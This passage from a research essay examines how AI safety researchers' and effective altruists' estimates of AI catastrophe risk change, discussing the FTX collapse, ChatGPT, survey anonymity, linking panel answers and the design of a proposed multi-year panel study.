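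Engagement would distort this comparison too. Highly engaged people tend to answer earlier and rate AI higher, so the average could fall during the survey without anyone changing their mind. A month is also a short time for ChatGPT to change people's priorities, and Muñoz and colleagues warn that a narrow window can miss effects that take time to develop.

Earlier answers from the same people would help with the first problem. Bargsted (2025) explores how to combine the method with panel data in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*. Rethink Priorities could try this with people who answered in both 2020 and 2022, comparing how far AI ratings had moved among those who answered earlier and later in the 2022 survey. Those who answered in early November would show how much ratings had changed before either shock.

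### One year later

Other records suggest that the collapse of FTX reduced recruitment. Giving What We Can received about 70% fewer new pledges in 2023 than in 2022. The movement's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month and began losing about 150 a month. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that engagement with its programmes declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in the first year of its new strategy.

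Rethink Priorities ran a supplementary survey from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. In *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers report that 39% of respondents had become less engaged with effective altruism over the previous year and 29% more engaged. They point out that people who had withdrawn altogether were much less likely to answer.

People could also leave the movement in name only. In the supplement, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. An AI safety researcher who did that might ignore a survey of effective altruists but keep the same job, so people who dropped out of this survey haven't necessarily left AI safety.

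Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 among people who answered in 2022 after the collapse. Among respondents whom the team could match across both surveys, it fell by 0.41 points, nearly twice as much, though the margin of error ranges from almost no fall to 0.86 points. The matched respondents had also been more satisfied in 2022, averaging 7.4.

These respondents recalled their satisfaction shortly after the collapse as 6.9, half a point below what they had recorded at the time. Measured from the recalled score, their satisfaction had hardly changed over the year, although the recorded scores show a fall. Moss and colleagues suggest that people may have been remembering a low point some months after the collapse, when they knew more about the scandal.

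By the 2024 survey, average satisfaction was back up to 7.11. People may have recovered from the scandal, or the unhappiest may have stopped answering.

Respondents' reasons for dissatisfaction make it hard to attribute the losses to FTX. Of the 304 people who gave a reason, 13% named FTX as a very important one, and 16% named too much focus on AI, other existential risks or the long-run future. If someone left because the movement had become absorbed in AI after ChatGPT, that would be selective exit caused by news about AI.

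The supplement can't show what happened to AI's priority rating. Its respondents divided the movement's resources among causes and gave AI 23% on average, but earlier surveys had not included that question. The next comparable ratings date from 2024, when AI's average was higher than in 2022. The 2022 average is also a poor baseline, because it combines answers given before either shock with answers given after both.

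### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI researchers also saw ChatGPT, but few of them depended on FTX's money. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers from 12 June to 3 August 2022, before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT came out, and again from 5 to 24 October 2023, almost a year after both events.

| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of human-level AI | 2029 | 2027 |
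| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

The forecast date for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, but the median risk estimate stayed at 5% and fewer people gave high estimates.

In 2022 the team invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original two conferences, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The wider pool is therefore unlikely to explain the 13-year difference.

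Unfinished questionnaires can't explain all of the fall in the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome either. Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the question about outcomes, compared with nearly everyone in 2023. Their mean was 14%. If the other 179 had all answered zero, the mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 9% of 2023. Differences in who ignored the invitation altogether could still have contributed to the fall.

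Researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner without becoming more worried, partly because they answered the risk question on the assumption that such machines will exist at some point. Someone who thinks the machines would be equally dangerous in 2047 or 2060 has no reason to change their answer. If the question had set a deadline such as 2050, the same person's estimate would have risen, because they would now think the machines more likely to arrive by then.

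ChatGPT was also only one of the year's events. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and two widely publicised letters warned of the dangers of AI. The two surveys measure the combined effect of these events on two different groups of people. They are still evidence that a year of dramatic AI news can greatly change what researchers expect without raising the typical estimate of the risk.

### Comparisons that partly separate the shocks

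To separate c from f, a researcher needs a measurement from before the shocks and a second group that experienced only one of them. The researcher can then subtract one group's change from the other's, as Girardi and colleagues did with economics and nutrition students. In the example above, suppose outsiders experienced only ChatGPT and their concern rose by four points. ChatGPT then accounts for four of the members' six points, and FTX for the other two.

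Economists call this difference-in-differences. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event, and that nobody reacted to the event before it happened (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023, *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes*). When each survey draws a fresh sample, researchers usually also assume that the make-up of each group stays the same.

The assumption that the group's make-up stays the same fails here, because FTX's collapse should have changed who belongs. Sant'Anna and Xu cite a study of how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales. Early internet users were younger and richer than later ones, so in a comparison that ignored this change, some of the difference between the two groups would have looked like an effect of Napster. Sant'Anna and Xu's method corrects for such changes only to the extent that the survey recorded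 the relevant characteristics. A panel avoids the problem by following the same people instead of drawing fresh samples, but its members can still choose not to answer, which *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) treats as a separate source of bias.

Using AI researchers as the comparison group for effective altruists also assumes that ChatGPT affected both groups equally. That is doubtful, since LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public reacted very differently to the same nine months of news. The researchers gave probabilities while effective altruists rated priorities, so one change can't be subtracted from the other. The researchers' steady 5% median is at most a reason to doubt that news alone made effective altruists much more concerned about AI.

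If people who cared little about the long-run future had left effective altruism after FTX collapsed, effective altruists' ratings of every longtermist cause should have risen. Between 2022 and 2024 the rating for AI rose, but those for biosecurity and nuclear security fell. That counts against a general departure of people with other priorities and suggests that something specific to AI, such as ChatGPT, raised its rating. The evidence isn't conclusive, because fading memories of the pandemic may have lowered biosecurity's rating, and ChatGPT may have attracted recruits who cared only about AI. The rating for animal welfare also rose, which neither FTX's collapse nor ChatGPT obviously explains.

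None of these comparisons uses p(doom) estimates from people who work on AI safety. Nobody seems to have surveyed them shortly before November 2022 and then surveyed the same people again. The closest substitute is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which happened to stop taking forecasts on the day the 2022 Effective Altruism Survey opened. Far more of its experts than its superforecasters had been to effective altruism meetups, so the experts had more reason to care about FTX, while both groups saw ChatGPT. Asking all 169 participants again in early 2023 would have been a good test, but the organisers went back to only a few of the forecasters.

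### Testing the events of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later reached 1,171. A public debate about slowing AI down followed in the autumn.

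These events could have changed many people's p(doom), but they have the same problem as November 2022. A caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) places the letter after an "extensive OpenAI security incident", so the incident may have caused any rise in estimates that summer. The organisers also chose when to publish. If they acted because colleagues were already becoming more worried, a rise that began before the letter would look like its effect in a simple comparison. More than a thousand people had signed by the end of the first day, so many of those closest to the letter probably knew about it in advance.

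Signing doesn't reveal a person's p(doom) either. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could want governments to be able to slow AI down, and someone at 50% might distrust the US government with the task. Only surveys that already had answers before July can show whether estimates changed:

| Survey | Latest known answers before the letter | What people answered | Can the organisers ask the same people again? |
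|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | May–June 2026 | Probability of an AI catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid | Yes |
| MATS applications | Before the summer 2026 programme | Ranking of AI risks | Yes, by email |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | Probability of extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Only if they can link the answers |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2024 | Results not yet published | Possibly |
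| Effective Altruism Survey | 2024 | Priority of AI | Some of them, by email |

LEAP has the best baseline, since it finished collecting its catastrophe forecasts seven weeks before the letter. But it had asked for them only once, and checking whether two groups were moving in parallel before the letter requires at least two earlier forecasts from each.

LEAP also has no group that the letter could not have reached. Its AI industry members may have paid more attention to the letter than its economists did, so comparing the two groups might reveal an effect, but both are small. In LEAP's second survey, 57 industry members and 60 economists responded. With groups of that size and a standard deviation of 15 points in individual changes, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of nearly eight points or more. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is only slightly higher than that,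 even if progress is rapid.

No published survey has a baseline for the signatories themselves. One of them, Stephanie Chan, wrote beside the letter that the speed of AI progress in recent years had been surprising "again and again", however often Chan updated those predictions. Chan is recalling a change of mind caused by news, and there are no earlier numbers to check that recollection against. Researchers could at least use the list of signatures as a baseline for the next such letter, to see who signs again and who has left the industry in the meantime.

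## Anonymity and candor in a small field

Anyone can check who signed an open letter a year ago, but people who state a p(doom) in a survey usually expect privacy. Whoever runs a panel has to link each person's answers from wave to wave, but some members may answer frankly only if nobody can identify them.

Removing names does little to protect anonymity in a field this small. Suppose that 600 people work in it, and that a researcher publishes each person's p(doom) beside their organisation (one of 30), role (one of three), year of entry (one of six) and gender (one of two). That makes 30 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 1,080 possible combinations. If people were spread across these at random, about 57% would have a combination that nobody else shared. Real organisations differ in size, and people at the smallest are the easiest to identify. Someone at an organisation of five would have about an 89% chance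 of being the only person there with their role, entry year and gender, compared with 6% at an organisation of 100.

A second wave makes people even easier to identify, because the linked record also shows who has changed jobs. Say 60 of the 600 move between waves. There are 870 possible moves from one of the 30 organisations to another, so if people moved at random, about 93% of the 60 would be the only person to make their particular move. Anyone who had seen such a person's new job announced on LinkedIn could find the matching record without knowing their role, entry year or gender.

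Written comments can also reveal who wrote them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI, and had AI agents try to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research. The agents named 11 people, and as far as the researchers could tell from checking by hand, nine of the names were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Bensinger released the results of his 2021 survey with respondents' comments and a chart of each person's answers, which used colours for organisations and shapes for kinds of work. A reader who knew the field well could probably have guessed some of the names.

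Broader categories make respondents harder to identify. Four types of organisation, three roles and two periods of entry give only 24 combinations, with an average of 25 people in each. But comparing entry cohorts requires the exact years of entry, so someone has to hold the detailed records even if nobody publishes them.

### Reluctance in both directions

There is little evidence that people in the field hold back. In 2021 one researcher recalled feeling uneasy while answering the August 2020 survey by Clarke and his colleagues, because he was giving 65% to things he expected well-regarded effective altruists to put at 10%. He worried about making himself or the community look weird. He gave his real numbers anyway, and he thought the survey was anonymous.

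Anonymity alone can't explain Bensinger's high figures, since earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower ones. A better clue is that the 17 people who left his question about employers blank gave a mean estimate of 45%, compared with 28% among the 22 who named an employer other than MIRI. People with high estimates may have been more reluctant to be identified. Alternatively, some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI, where the mean was 80%, though it would take five or six of them to account for the whole difference.

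The February 2026 summit survey has another filter, since the organisers published only the answers of the 59 people who consented. They don't say how many refused. If ten others answered but refused consent, including them would raise the mean from the published 34% to 38% if they averaged 60%, or lower it to 31% if they averaged 10%. The same rule would distort a panel more if people who changed their minds also became less willing to consent.

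Inside the field, unlike in public, a low estimate may be more awkward than a high one, because a researcher who says 1% may be asked why they work there. Sceptics on the Effective Altruism Forum disagree about how strong that pressure is. One described it as massive, while another complained more of indifference than of censorship. A reader replied that the second sceptic's estimate seemed close to the community's median, in which case it would not have provoked much reaction.

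Joining the field could therefore reverse the pressure on a person's answers. A woman who privately puts the risk at 20% throughout might say 10% as a student among sceptics and 30% two years later among worried colleagues. Each answer is only ten points off, but the panel would record a 20-point rise that looks just like socialisation.

### Experiments with anonymous forms

No one seems to have tested whether AI safety researchers give different estimates when they answer anonymously. Several teams have run such tests on soldiers and veterans, who may fear what will happen if they admit to mental illness.

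For *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) surveyed 611 British military personnel in Iraq, alternately handing out two versions of a form. One had spaces for name, service number and home address, and the other had no identifying questions. The team promised everyone confidentiality. Symptoms that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were reported by 4.8% of those with the anonymous form and 1.7% of those who gave their names. That is almost a threefold difference, but it rests on only 15 people in the anonymous group and five in the named group. For more common mental disorders the gap was smaller, 22.9% against 18.1%, and could be due to chance.

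*Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, in Psychiatric News, describes an American study in which the same soldiers answered the same questions on the army's routine screening and on an anonymous questionnaire. On the routine screening, 4.2% met the criteria for depression or PTSD, compared with 12.1% on the anonymous questionnaire. But the routine form went into a soldier's medical record, and many believed that a positive result would delay their return home, so they had consequences to fear as well as a lack of privacy. A p(doom) survey run by an employer or a funder might raise similar worries, even if it promised confidentiality.

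A survey form that draws more admissions may not be drawing more honest answers. *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (Murdoch, Simon and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial that sent postal questionnaires to 324 male veterans, randomly assigned to three levels of privacy. Reports of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% and were highest at the middle level, whereas they should have risen with each level if privacy simply made people more honest. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that different promises of privacy may attract different people. Privacy made no clear difference to the response rate, but paying $20 instead of $10 raised it from 53% to 68%.

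Anonymity may also make people careless. In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (2012), Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues reach the conclusion in their title and point out that more admissions of unwelcome attitudes don't prove greater accuracy. Someone who will never have to stand by a number may spend less time on it, which matters for a question as hard as p(doom). Anonymity doesn't guarantee frankness either. In the experiment Coffman, Coffman and Ericson report in *Size of LGBT population and magnitude of anti-gay sentiment*, people under-reported both LGBT identity and hostility to gay people even under anonymous and very private conditions. So people may hide answers that would embarrass them in front of quite different audiences, and both a high and a low p(doom) might be such answers.

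A survey of the field could easily copy the British design by asking a random half of its respondents for their names and comparing the two halves' estimates. With 150 people in each half and a standard deviation of 24 points, it could reliably detect a difference of about eight points. Murdoch's result is a reason to assign the forms only after people have started the survey, so that the promise of anonymity can't affect who takes part.

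### Linking one person's answers

The Effective Altruism Survey matched 184 respondents using hashed email addresses. A hash can't be reversed, but an attacker can hash a list of likely addresses and look for the same codes in the data. Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, in *Four cents to deanonymize*, calculated that at 2018 prices an attacker could hash every email address in the world, roughly five billion of them, in some ten milliseconds and for under 0.01 cents. In a field of 600 people, most of the names are on staff pages, and guessing ten addresses per person would produce only 6,000 codes to check. Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned companies in 2024 not to treat hashed data as anonymous.

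Sandnes (2021) explains in *CANDIDATE* that adding a secret string of characters, called a salt, to every address before hashing it defeats this attack. The protection lasts only while the salt stays secret. Sandnes also shortens the codes so that several people could share each one, and recommends about ten times as many possible codes as participants. This hides someone well among the millions of names in a phone book but poorly in a small field. With 6,000 possible codes and 600 people, about 90% would have a code that nobody else in the field shared.

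Work email addresses also change when people change jobs, which is when researchers studying the field most need to find them. The 2022 Effective Altruism Survey used a log-in instead. Moss and Sleegers explained that it could fill in a person's earlier answers only if they had taken the 2020 survey and shared their data with the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to *Please take the 2020 EA Survey* (2020), people's data, including names and email addresses, was shared automatically unless they opted out on the first page. Someone with an unpopular opinion might have preferred not to share it with the centre.

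Respondents can instead build their own code from facts that don't change, such as the first letter of their mother's name, their number of older brothers and their month of birth. No one has to store a name, but some codes don't match because people misremember or answer differently the second time. *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data* (1984) reports that researchers could link 92% of school students after a month and 78% after a year. In *Matching Anonymous Pre-Posttests Using Subject-Generated Information*, researchers used a hidden sticker system to check the matches for 745 students. The codes matched 75.2% of the pairs correctly, left 22.1% unmatched and joined 2.7% to the wrong person.

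Unmatched codes add to attrition. If 70% of a panel answers the second survey and the codes match three quarters of those people, the researcher has both answers for only 53% of the panel. Wrong matches create false changes of mind in the data. At the rate in that study, about seven of every 200 matched pairs would join two different people. With estimates as spread out as those at the 2026 summit, about four of those seven pairs would show an apparent change of more than 20 points.

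The errors also build up over a long study. Beckord's *Challenges in Assigning Panel Data With Cryptographic Self-generated Codes* describes a German crime survey that used such codes for 13 waves. The codes were often ambiguous or wrong, and the researchers had to compare respondents' handwriting to settle the matches, which an online survey can't do. In a field where many colleagues are friends, some of them will also know the facts used to make the codes, such as a person's birthday and how many brothers they have.

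Murdoch and colleagues printed a short code on each anonymous questionnaire to link it to facts already on file, such as a veteran's age band and branch of service, without identifying anybody. Many veterans shared each code. A second survey of AI safety researchers could do the same with a broad band for each person's first estimate, say 20–40%. The surveyors would learn how the average answer in each band had changed, but not which people had changed their answers. This would not work for long, because nobody could link a third answer to the second.

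The most dependable method is to have a custodian hold the names. The custodian sends each member a personal link tied to a random code, and the researchers receive the answers labelled only with that code. Neither the custodian nor the researchers can then look up who gave an answer. The researchers might still guess who someone is from their organisation and entry year, so the custodian should first group those details into broad categories, or run the detailed analyses on the researchers' behalf. Members don't have to remember anything, and the custodian can trace those who change jobs.

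Bond University in Australia used an arrangement like this for a survey of student health. *Reflections on the Development and Implementation of a University Student Health and Well-being Online Survey* describes how the faculty's statistician, acting as custodian, replaced the students' own codes with new ones before the researchers saw the data, and kept the key in a file that no one else could open. In AI safety, an insider with the key might one day interview a respondent for a job or review their grant application, so a survey centre with no ties to the field would be a better custodian.

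Even an outside custodian can promise confidentiality but not anonymity. By Sandnes's test, data isn't truly anonymous if someone can find a person's data to delete it on request. Fear and colleagues did without anonymity in their wider research on the British forces because names let them follow the same people, whereas a comparable anonymous study of American troops could show only how the averages changed.

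### Hiding each answer in chance

A technique called randomised response protects people even from the custodian. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of the field has a p(doom) above 50%. Each member privately spins a wheel that has a 75% chance of landing on "my estimate is above 50%" and a 25% chance of landing on the opposite statement. They answer true or false without revealing which statement came up.

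If the real share is 30%, then the share who answer "true" will be

0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 40%,

and the researcher can work backwards from it:

real share = (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 30%.

Dividing by 0.5 doubles any sampling error, which makes the method expensive. With n replies, the variance of the estimated share is

direct question: 0.30 × 0.70 / n = 0.21 / n

randomised response: 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.5² × n) = 0.96 / n.

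The second variance is about 4.6 times the first, so 200 indirect replies give only as much precision as 44 direct ones. The margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points to about 14.

In return, a "true" proves little about the person who gave it. The chance that their estimate is above 50% rises only from 30% to 56%. But the protection weakens if members spin again at each wave, because someone who answers "true" twice without having changed sides has a 79% chance of being above 50%. Fresh spins also create false movement, since 37.5% of members will give one "true" and one "false" even if nobody changes their mind. The researcher can correct the overall share for this, but with the same 200 people at both waves, they could reliably detect only a shift of about 25 points or more.

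Members could avoid both problems by keeping the same secret statement for every wave. A person whose view hadn't changed would always give the same answer, and a switch would show that a person had crossed 50% without proving in which direction. But members would have to remember or store their statement for years, and a forgotten one would look like a change of mind.

The method also depends on people following the instructions. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) tested it in a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults, and found that respondents were either unable or unwilling to use it properly. AI safety researchers should have no trouble with the arithmetic, but some may be unwilling to follow the instructions. A sceptic whose wheel lands on the opposite statement has to answer "true", even though the record may make them look alarmed.

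## A study that could answer the question

No survey has recorded people's p(doom) before they entered AI safety, recorded it for similar people who stayed out, and kept recording it for those who later left the field. A single study could do all three.

### Who would take part

The study would recruit people as they apply to AI safety programmes in spring 2027, autumn 2027 and spring 2028. Every participating programme would put the same question on its application form. Applicants would answer it again one, two and three years later, whether or not they got in, so the last answers would arrive in spring 2031.

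The study should include introductory courses as well as selective fellowships, because course applicants have usually heard fewer of the arguments. Some of them will later apply for a fellowship, and comparing their answers from both applications will show how much their estimates changed in between. In a study of fellowships alone, that change would be mistaken for selection.

Using three rounds guards against one unusual set of recruits skewing the results. It also helps with sudden news, because each cohort hears it at a different stage. If an AI system causes a disaster in early 2028, the first cohort will hear about it after most of a year in the field, while the third will hear about it when filling in the form.

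Rejected applicants are the main comparison group, since their estimates start close to those of the people who get in. Two more groups would answer the same questions. Current members of the field would account for most of the people who leave it during the study, and their answers would show whether estimates keep rising after the first few years. Comparing applicants with machine learning researchers outside the field would show how much more worried applicants already are when they apply. The organisers would randomly split each of these two groups into thirds, and each third would answer in the same weeks as one cohort of applicants.

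Asking people every year may change what they think. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports on four rounds of interviews with museum staff about AI between 2023 and 2026. It raises the possibility that the interviews led people to pay more attention to AI or to rehearse a tidy story of how they had changed. To measure this effect, researchers could give a random fifth of each group only the first and last surveys. If their estimates change by a different amount from everyone else's, the yearly questions are a likely reason.

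### What to ask

In the main question, respondents would give the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100, with disempowerment defined the same way in every survey. A second question could copy LEAP's wording about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so that the answers could be compared with those of LEAP's experts. LEAP asks that question separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. Those scenarios will be out of date by the last survey in 2031, so the main question shouldn't depend on them.

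Two other questions that the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's members would help show what kind of change has happened. One was about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The other was about a much smaller AI accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, which the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050. If newcomers raise their estimates for pandemics and nuclear war as much as for AI, they have probably become more pessimistic in general. If they raise their p(doom) but not their estimate for the smaller event, the field's arguments about extinction are a better explanation.

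### Who counts as in the field

A person enters the field on the first day of a job, grant or programme place whose stated main purpose is AI safety. The position must take up at least half their working time for three months. They leave once they have gone six months without such a position. The thresholds matter less than setting them in advance and defining entry and exit without reference to beliefs. If researchers counted people as leavers because they had stopped worrying about AI, leavers would have low risk estimates by definition.

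Under these rules, a safety researcher who moves to a product team at the same AI company has left, even if their p(doom) is 90%. Someone who takes a safety job for the salary has entered, even if they think the risk is only 1%. These classifications will look odd, but such cases help the study find out how closely careers follow beliefs.

Coders would work from public profiles and staff pages, without seeing anyone's estimates or knowing whether a programme had accepted that person. The organisers should also record the reason for each missing answer. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan review of research on attrition, distinguishes between failing to locate people, failing to contact them and failing to gain their cooperation. Someone whose email address has changed may only have a new job, whereas someone who refuses may have lost patience with the subject.

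### Three results and what they would mean

The study would publish three main numbers, all in log-odds:

- **Gap at application:** the average estimate of applicants who later join, minus that of the outside researchers.
- **Extra change:** the average change among people who join, minus the change among applicants who stay out.
- **Exit gap:** the average estimate of people who later leave, minus that of people who stay, both from a survey taken before the departures.

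The organisers would agree in advance how to read each combination:

| Explanation | Gap at application | Extra change | Exit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Above zero | About zero | About zero |
| Socialisation | About zero | Above zero | About zero |
| Selective exit | About zero | About zero | Below zero |
| Selection and socialisation | Above zero | Above zero | About zero |
| Selection and selective exit | Above zero | About zero | Below zero |
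| Socialisation and selective exit | About zero | Above zero | Below zero |
| All three | Above zero | Above zero | Below zero |
| News only | About zero | About zero | About zero |

In the last row, everybody's estimates may rise, but the rise is unrelated to joining or leaving the field. The extra change could also be negative, which would mean that working in the field lowers people's estimates.

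"About zero" needs a definition, because a small study can fail to find an effect that exists. One reasonable rule is that the whole 95% confidence interval must lie between −0.3 and +0.3. With 174 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.0, the interval extends about 0.21 on either side of the estimate. An extra change of 0.05 would count as about zero. An extra change of 0.15 would have an interval from −0.06 to 0.36, and the organisers would have to report that they couldn't tell whether the effect was about zero. The exit gap needs a wider margin, such as 0.5, because fewer people leave.

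The gap at application will almost certainly be above zero, so the sizes of the three numbers matter more than their signs. Suppose the average estimate, taken in log-odds and converted back, is 5% for outside researchers, 15% for applicants who later join and 25% for current members. Members are then 1.85 above outsiders in log-odds, and 1.21 of that, about two thirds, was already there at application. If joining adds 0.3, it accounts for nearly half of the remaining 0.64. Selective exit could explain the rest, or earlier recruits may have been more worried than today's.

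The extra change can make joining appear to raise estimates even when it doesn't. A rejected applicant who stops worrying about AI has less reason to apply again, so people whose estimates fall are more likely to stay out. Comparing everyone who received an offer with near-miss applicants, regardless of who later joined, avoids this problem but requires many more people.

### How many people it needs

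The number of people who must answer both the first and last surveys is

n = 7.84 × variance / effect².

The 7.84 is the square of the 2.8 used earlier, and gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.0 in log-odds and the organisers want to detect an average change of 0.3, such as a move from 20% to 25%. A single group then needs 7.84 × 1.0 / 0.09, or about 87 people. Comparing two groups doubles the variance, so each needs about 174. To allow for 40% of them dropping out, each group should start with 174 / 0.6, or about 290 people.

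If, as assumed before, 90% of people with offers join and 40% of near misses do, the two groups will differ by only half the effect of joining, or 0.15. Detecting that smaller difference requires four times the sample.

| Comparison | Needed at the end | Needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Change in one group | 87 | 145 |
| People who join and people who stay out | 174 in each | 290 in each |
| Offers and near misses | 697 in each | 1,160 in each |

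The standard deviation of 1.0 is a guess, since nobody has published a figure for AI safety researchers. If the true figure is 1.5, every number in the table more than doubles. Asking some participants again after two weeks would show early how much of the variation is noise.

The exit gap depends less on who keeps answering, because the estimates come from before people left and the departures come from public records. If a tenth of 290 members leave each year, about 79 will have left after three years. Assuming members' estimates have a standard deviation of 1.5, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 0.55 between leavers and stayers, such as 16% versus 25%.

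### Whether the field is large enough

By one person's count of organisations in September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety, 620 of them in technical research. The same person's estimate for 2022 was about 400. If the two counts are comparable, at least 700 of the 1,100 had joined within three years, so newcomers' risk estimates have a large effect on the field's average.

The 2025 count is probably too low. It omits many academics who do safety research under another name. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that his group had about 18 technical staff, but the count listed only 10. The count also includes only about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson gave a higher figure in her March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's summary of the column,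 *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people working on safety at those three companies and xAI. Replacing the 105 with 373 brings the whole field to nearly 1,400.

A panel of 290 current members would be between a fifth and a quarter of a field that size. Only 38% of the people Bensinger invited in 2021 answered, and at that rate the organisers would have to invite about 770 people, more than half the field. One study could do that, but probably not several competing ones.

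AI safety research programmes could supply more people. One spring estimate is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish them in 2026. Three application rounds cover about a year and a half of admissions, so programmes that make about a third of all offers could supply the 1,160 people with offers that the study needs. Some people attend two or three programmes, though, and the study must count each of them only once.

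No single programme could run the near-miss comparison well. By the counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), three rounds like the last one would yield 378 offers and 189 people on waiting lists. If 40% of each group dropped out, the study could reliably detect an effect of joining only if it was at least 0.64 in log-odds, enough to move someone's estimate from 20% to 32%. MATS could enlarge the comparison group with the 330 applicants per round who reached a work test or interview but whom no stream ranked. However, they are probably weaker candidates than those on the waiting list, so adding them would make the two groups less alike.

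There are many outside researchers to recruit, but it is hard to keep them in a study. Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 conference authors in 2019, and 20% responded. They also wrote again to people who had responded in 2016, and 24% of them replied. If the outside group shrank that much, the organisers would need to send about 3,600 invitations and start with 725 people to finish with 174. Contacting participants every year and paying them should improve on this, as should a short survey that asks for p(doom) first, since 214 of Zhang and colleagues' respondents skipped the forecasting questions.

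### Who could run it, and what it would cost

Paying participants $50 for each survey after the application form would cost about $550,000 if everyone answered every time. Employing two staff for four and a half years might bring the total to $1.6 million. That is about 2% of the spending on the field's talent programmes, which the evaluation specialist who audited them put at $70 million or more.

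The study should pay participants for finishing. Forecasting panels often pay for accuracy too. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, for example, promises an extra $300 to forecasters who complete 12 months and rank in the top half for accuracy. That wouldn't work for forecasts about 2100, because nobody can score them in time to pay the forecasters.

Someone with no stake in the answer is hard to find. The people running a fellowship programme would rather not learn that their fellows only absorb their colleagues' opinions, while a prominent sceptic might welcome that result. The main funders of AI safety have paid for much of the existing research on p(doom). Even the Social Science Prediction Platform, an academic service, makes its payments through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The best choice would be a university survey centre with money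 from a general science funder. One worried researcher and one sceptic could approve the questions and the table of predictions before any answers came in, but neither should see the data early.

Preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting data, would stop the organisers from choosing whichever method gave the result they liked. They could still improve the method later. Zhang and colleagues registered a plan, later adopted what they considered a better way of combining forecasts, and ran the original analysis as well so that readers could compare the two. The plan for this study should fix the wording, the definitions of entry and exit, the treatment of 0% answers and the margins for "about zero". Participating programmes should also agree at the start that the organisers will publish whatever they find, so that no programme can withdraw after seeing its own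 results.

### Cheaper versions

The cheapest useful step is to add the risk question to application forms now, with a box that lets applicants agree to research use and later contact. This costs almost nothing, and with a matching survey of outsiders, researchers could measure within months how much the two groups' estimates differ at application. Programmes could decide later whether to pay for follow-ups. Kairos, an organisation that supports university AI safety groups, is already building a database of programme participants and applicants who consent to share their information, which could make them easier to find.

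Another option is to resurvey people who have answered before. Grace's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. Even if only 14% answered again, which is the proportion whose timing forecasts Zhang and colleagues could match, there would be about 390 pairs of answers. That is enough to detect an average change of 0.14 in log-odds, and would give a good measure of how news has affected AI researchers since 2023. It would provide little evidence about the effect of joining AI safety, because few respondents will have done so.

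A second survey of the leaders polled at the February 2026 summit would be less informative. If 60% of the 59 replied and the organisers could link their new answers to their old ones, the survey would reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise from 25% to 35%.

### The objection that three years is too long

The study would end in 2031, but the gap at application would be available in 2027 and the first estimate of the extra change in 2028. The later surveys would mainly show whether changes last and who leaves. The early results matter because some people in the field expect human-level AI within a few years, and Christiano has said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three, so results from 2031 may seem to them too late to be useful.

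Publishing early has a drawback, because participants may read the results. In the Delphi method, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reviews, organisers deliberately show experts the group's anonymous answers so that they can revise their own. Here that would influence the estimates being studied, since a newcomer who learned that colleagues average 25% might move towards that figure. Interim reports could reduce the problem by giving only the differences between groups, not their averages.

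Rapid change in AI makes a comparison group more important. If members' estimates jump suddenly, researchers can compare them with the estimates of applicants who did not join to see how much of the jump was a response to news.

A more serious difficulty is that the field may change radically. AI systems already do a growing share of research at the leading companies. If they take over most safety research by 2029, programmes may stop admitting people, and members may lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. The exit gap would then mean little. The organisers can prepare by recording why each job or programme ended, and by making the one-year comparison their main test and using the third year to check whether the change lasted.
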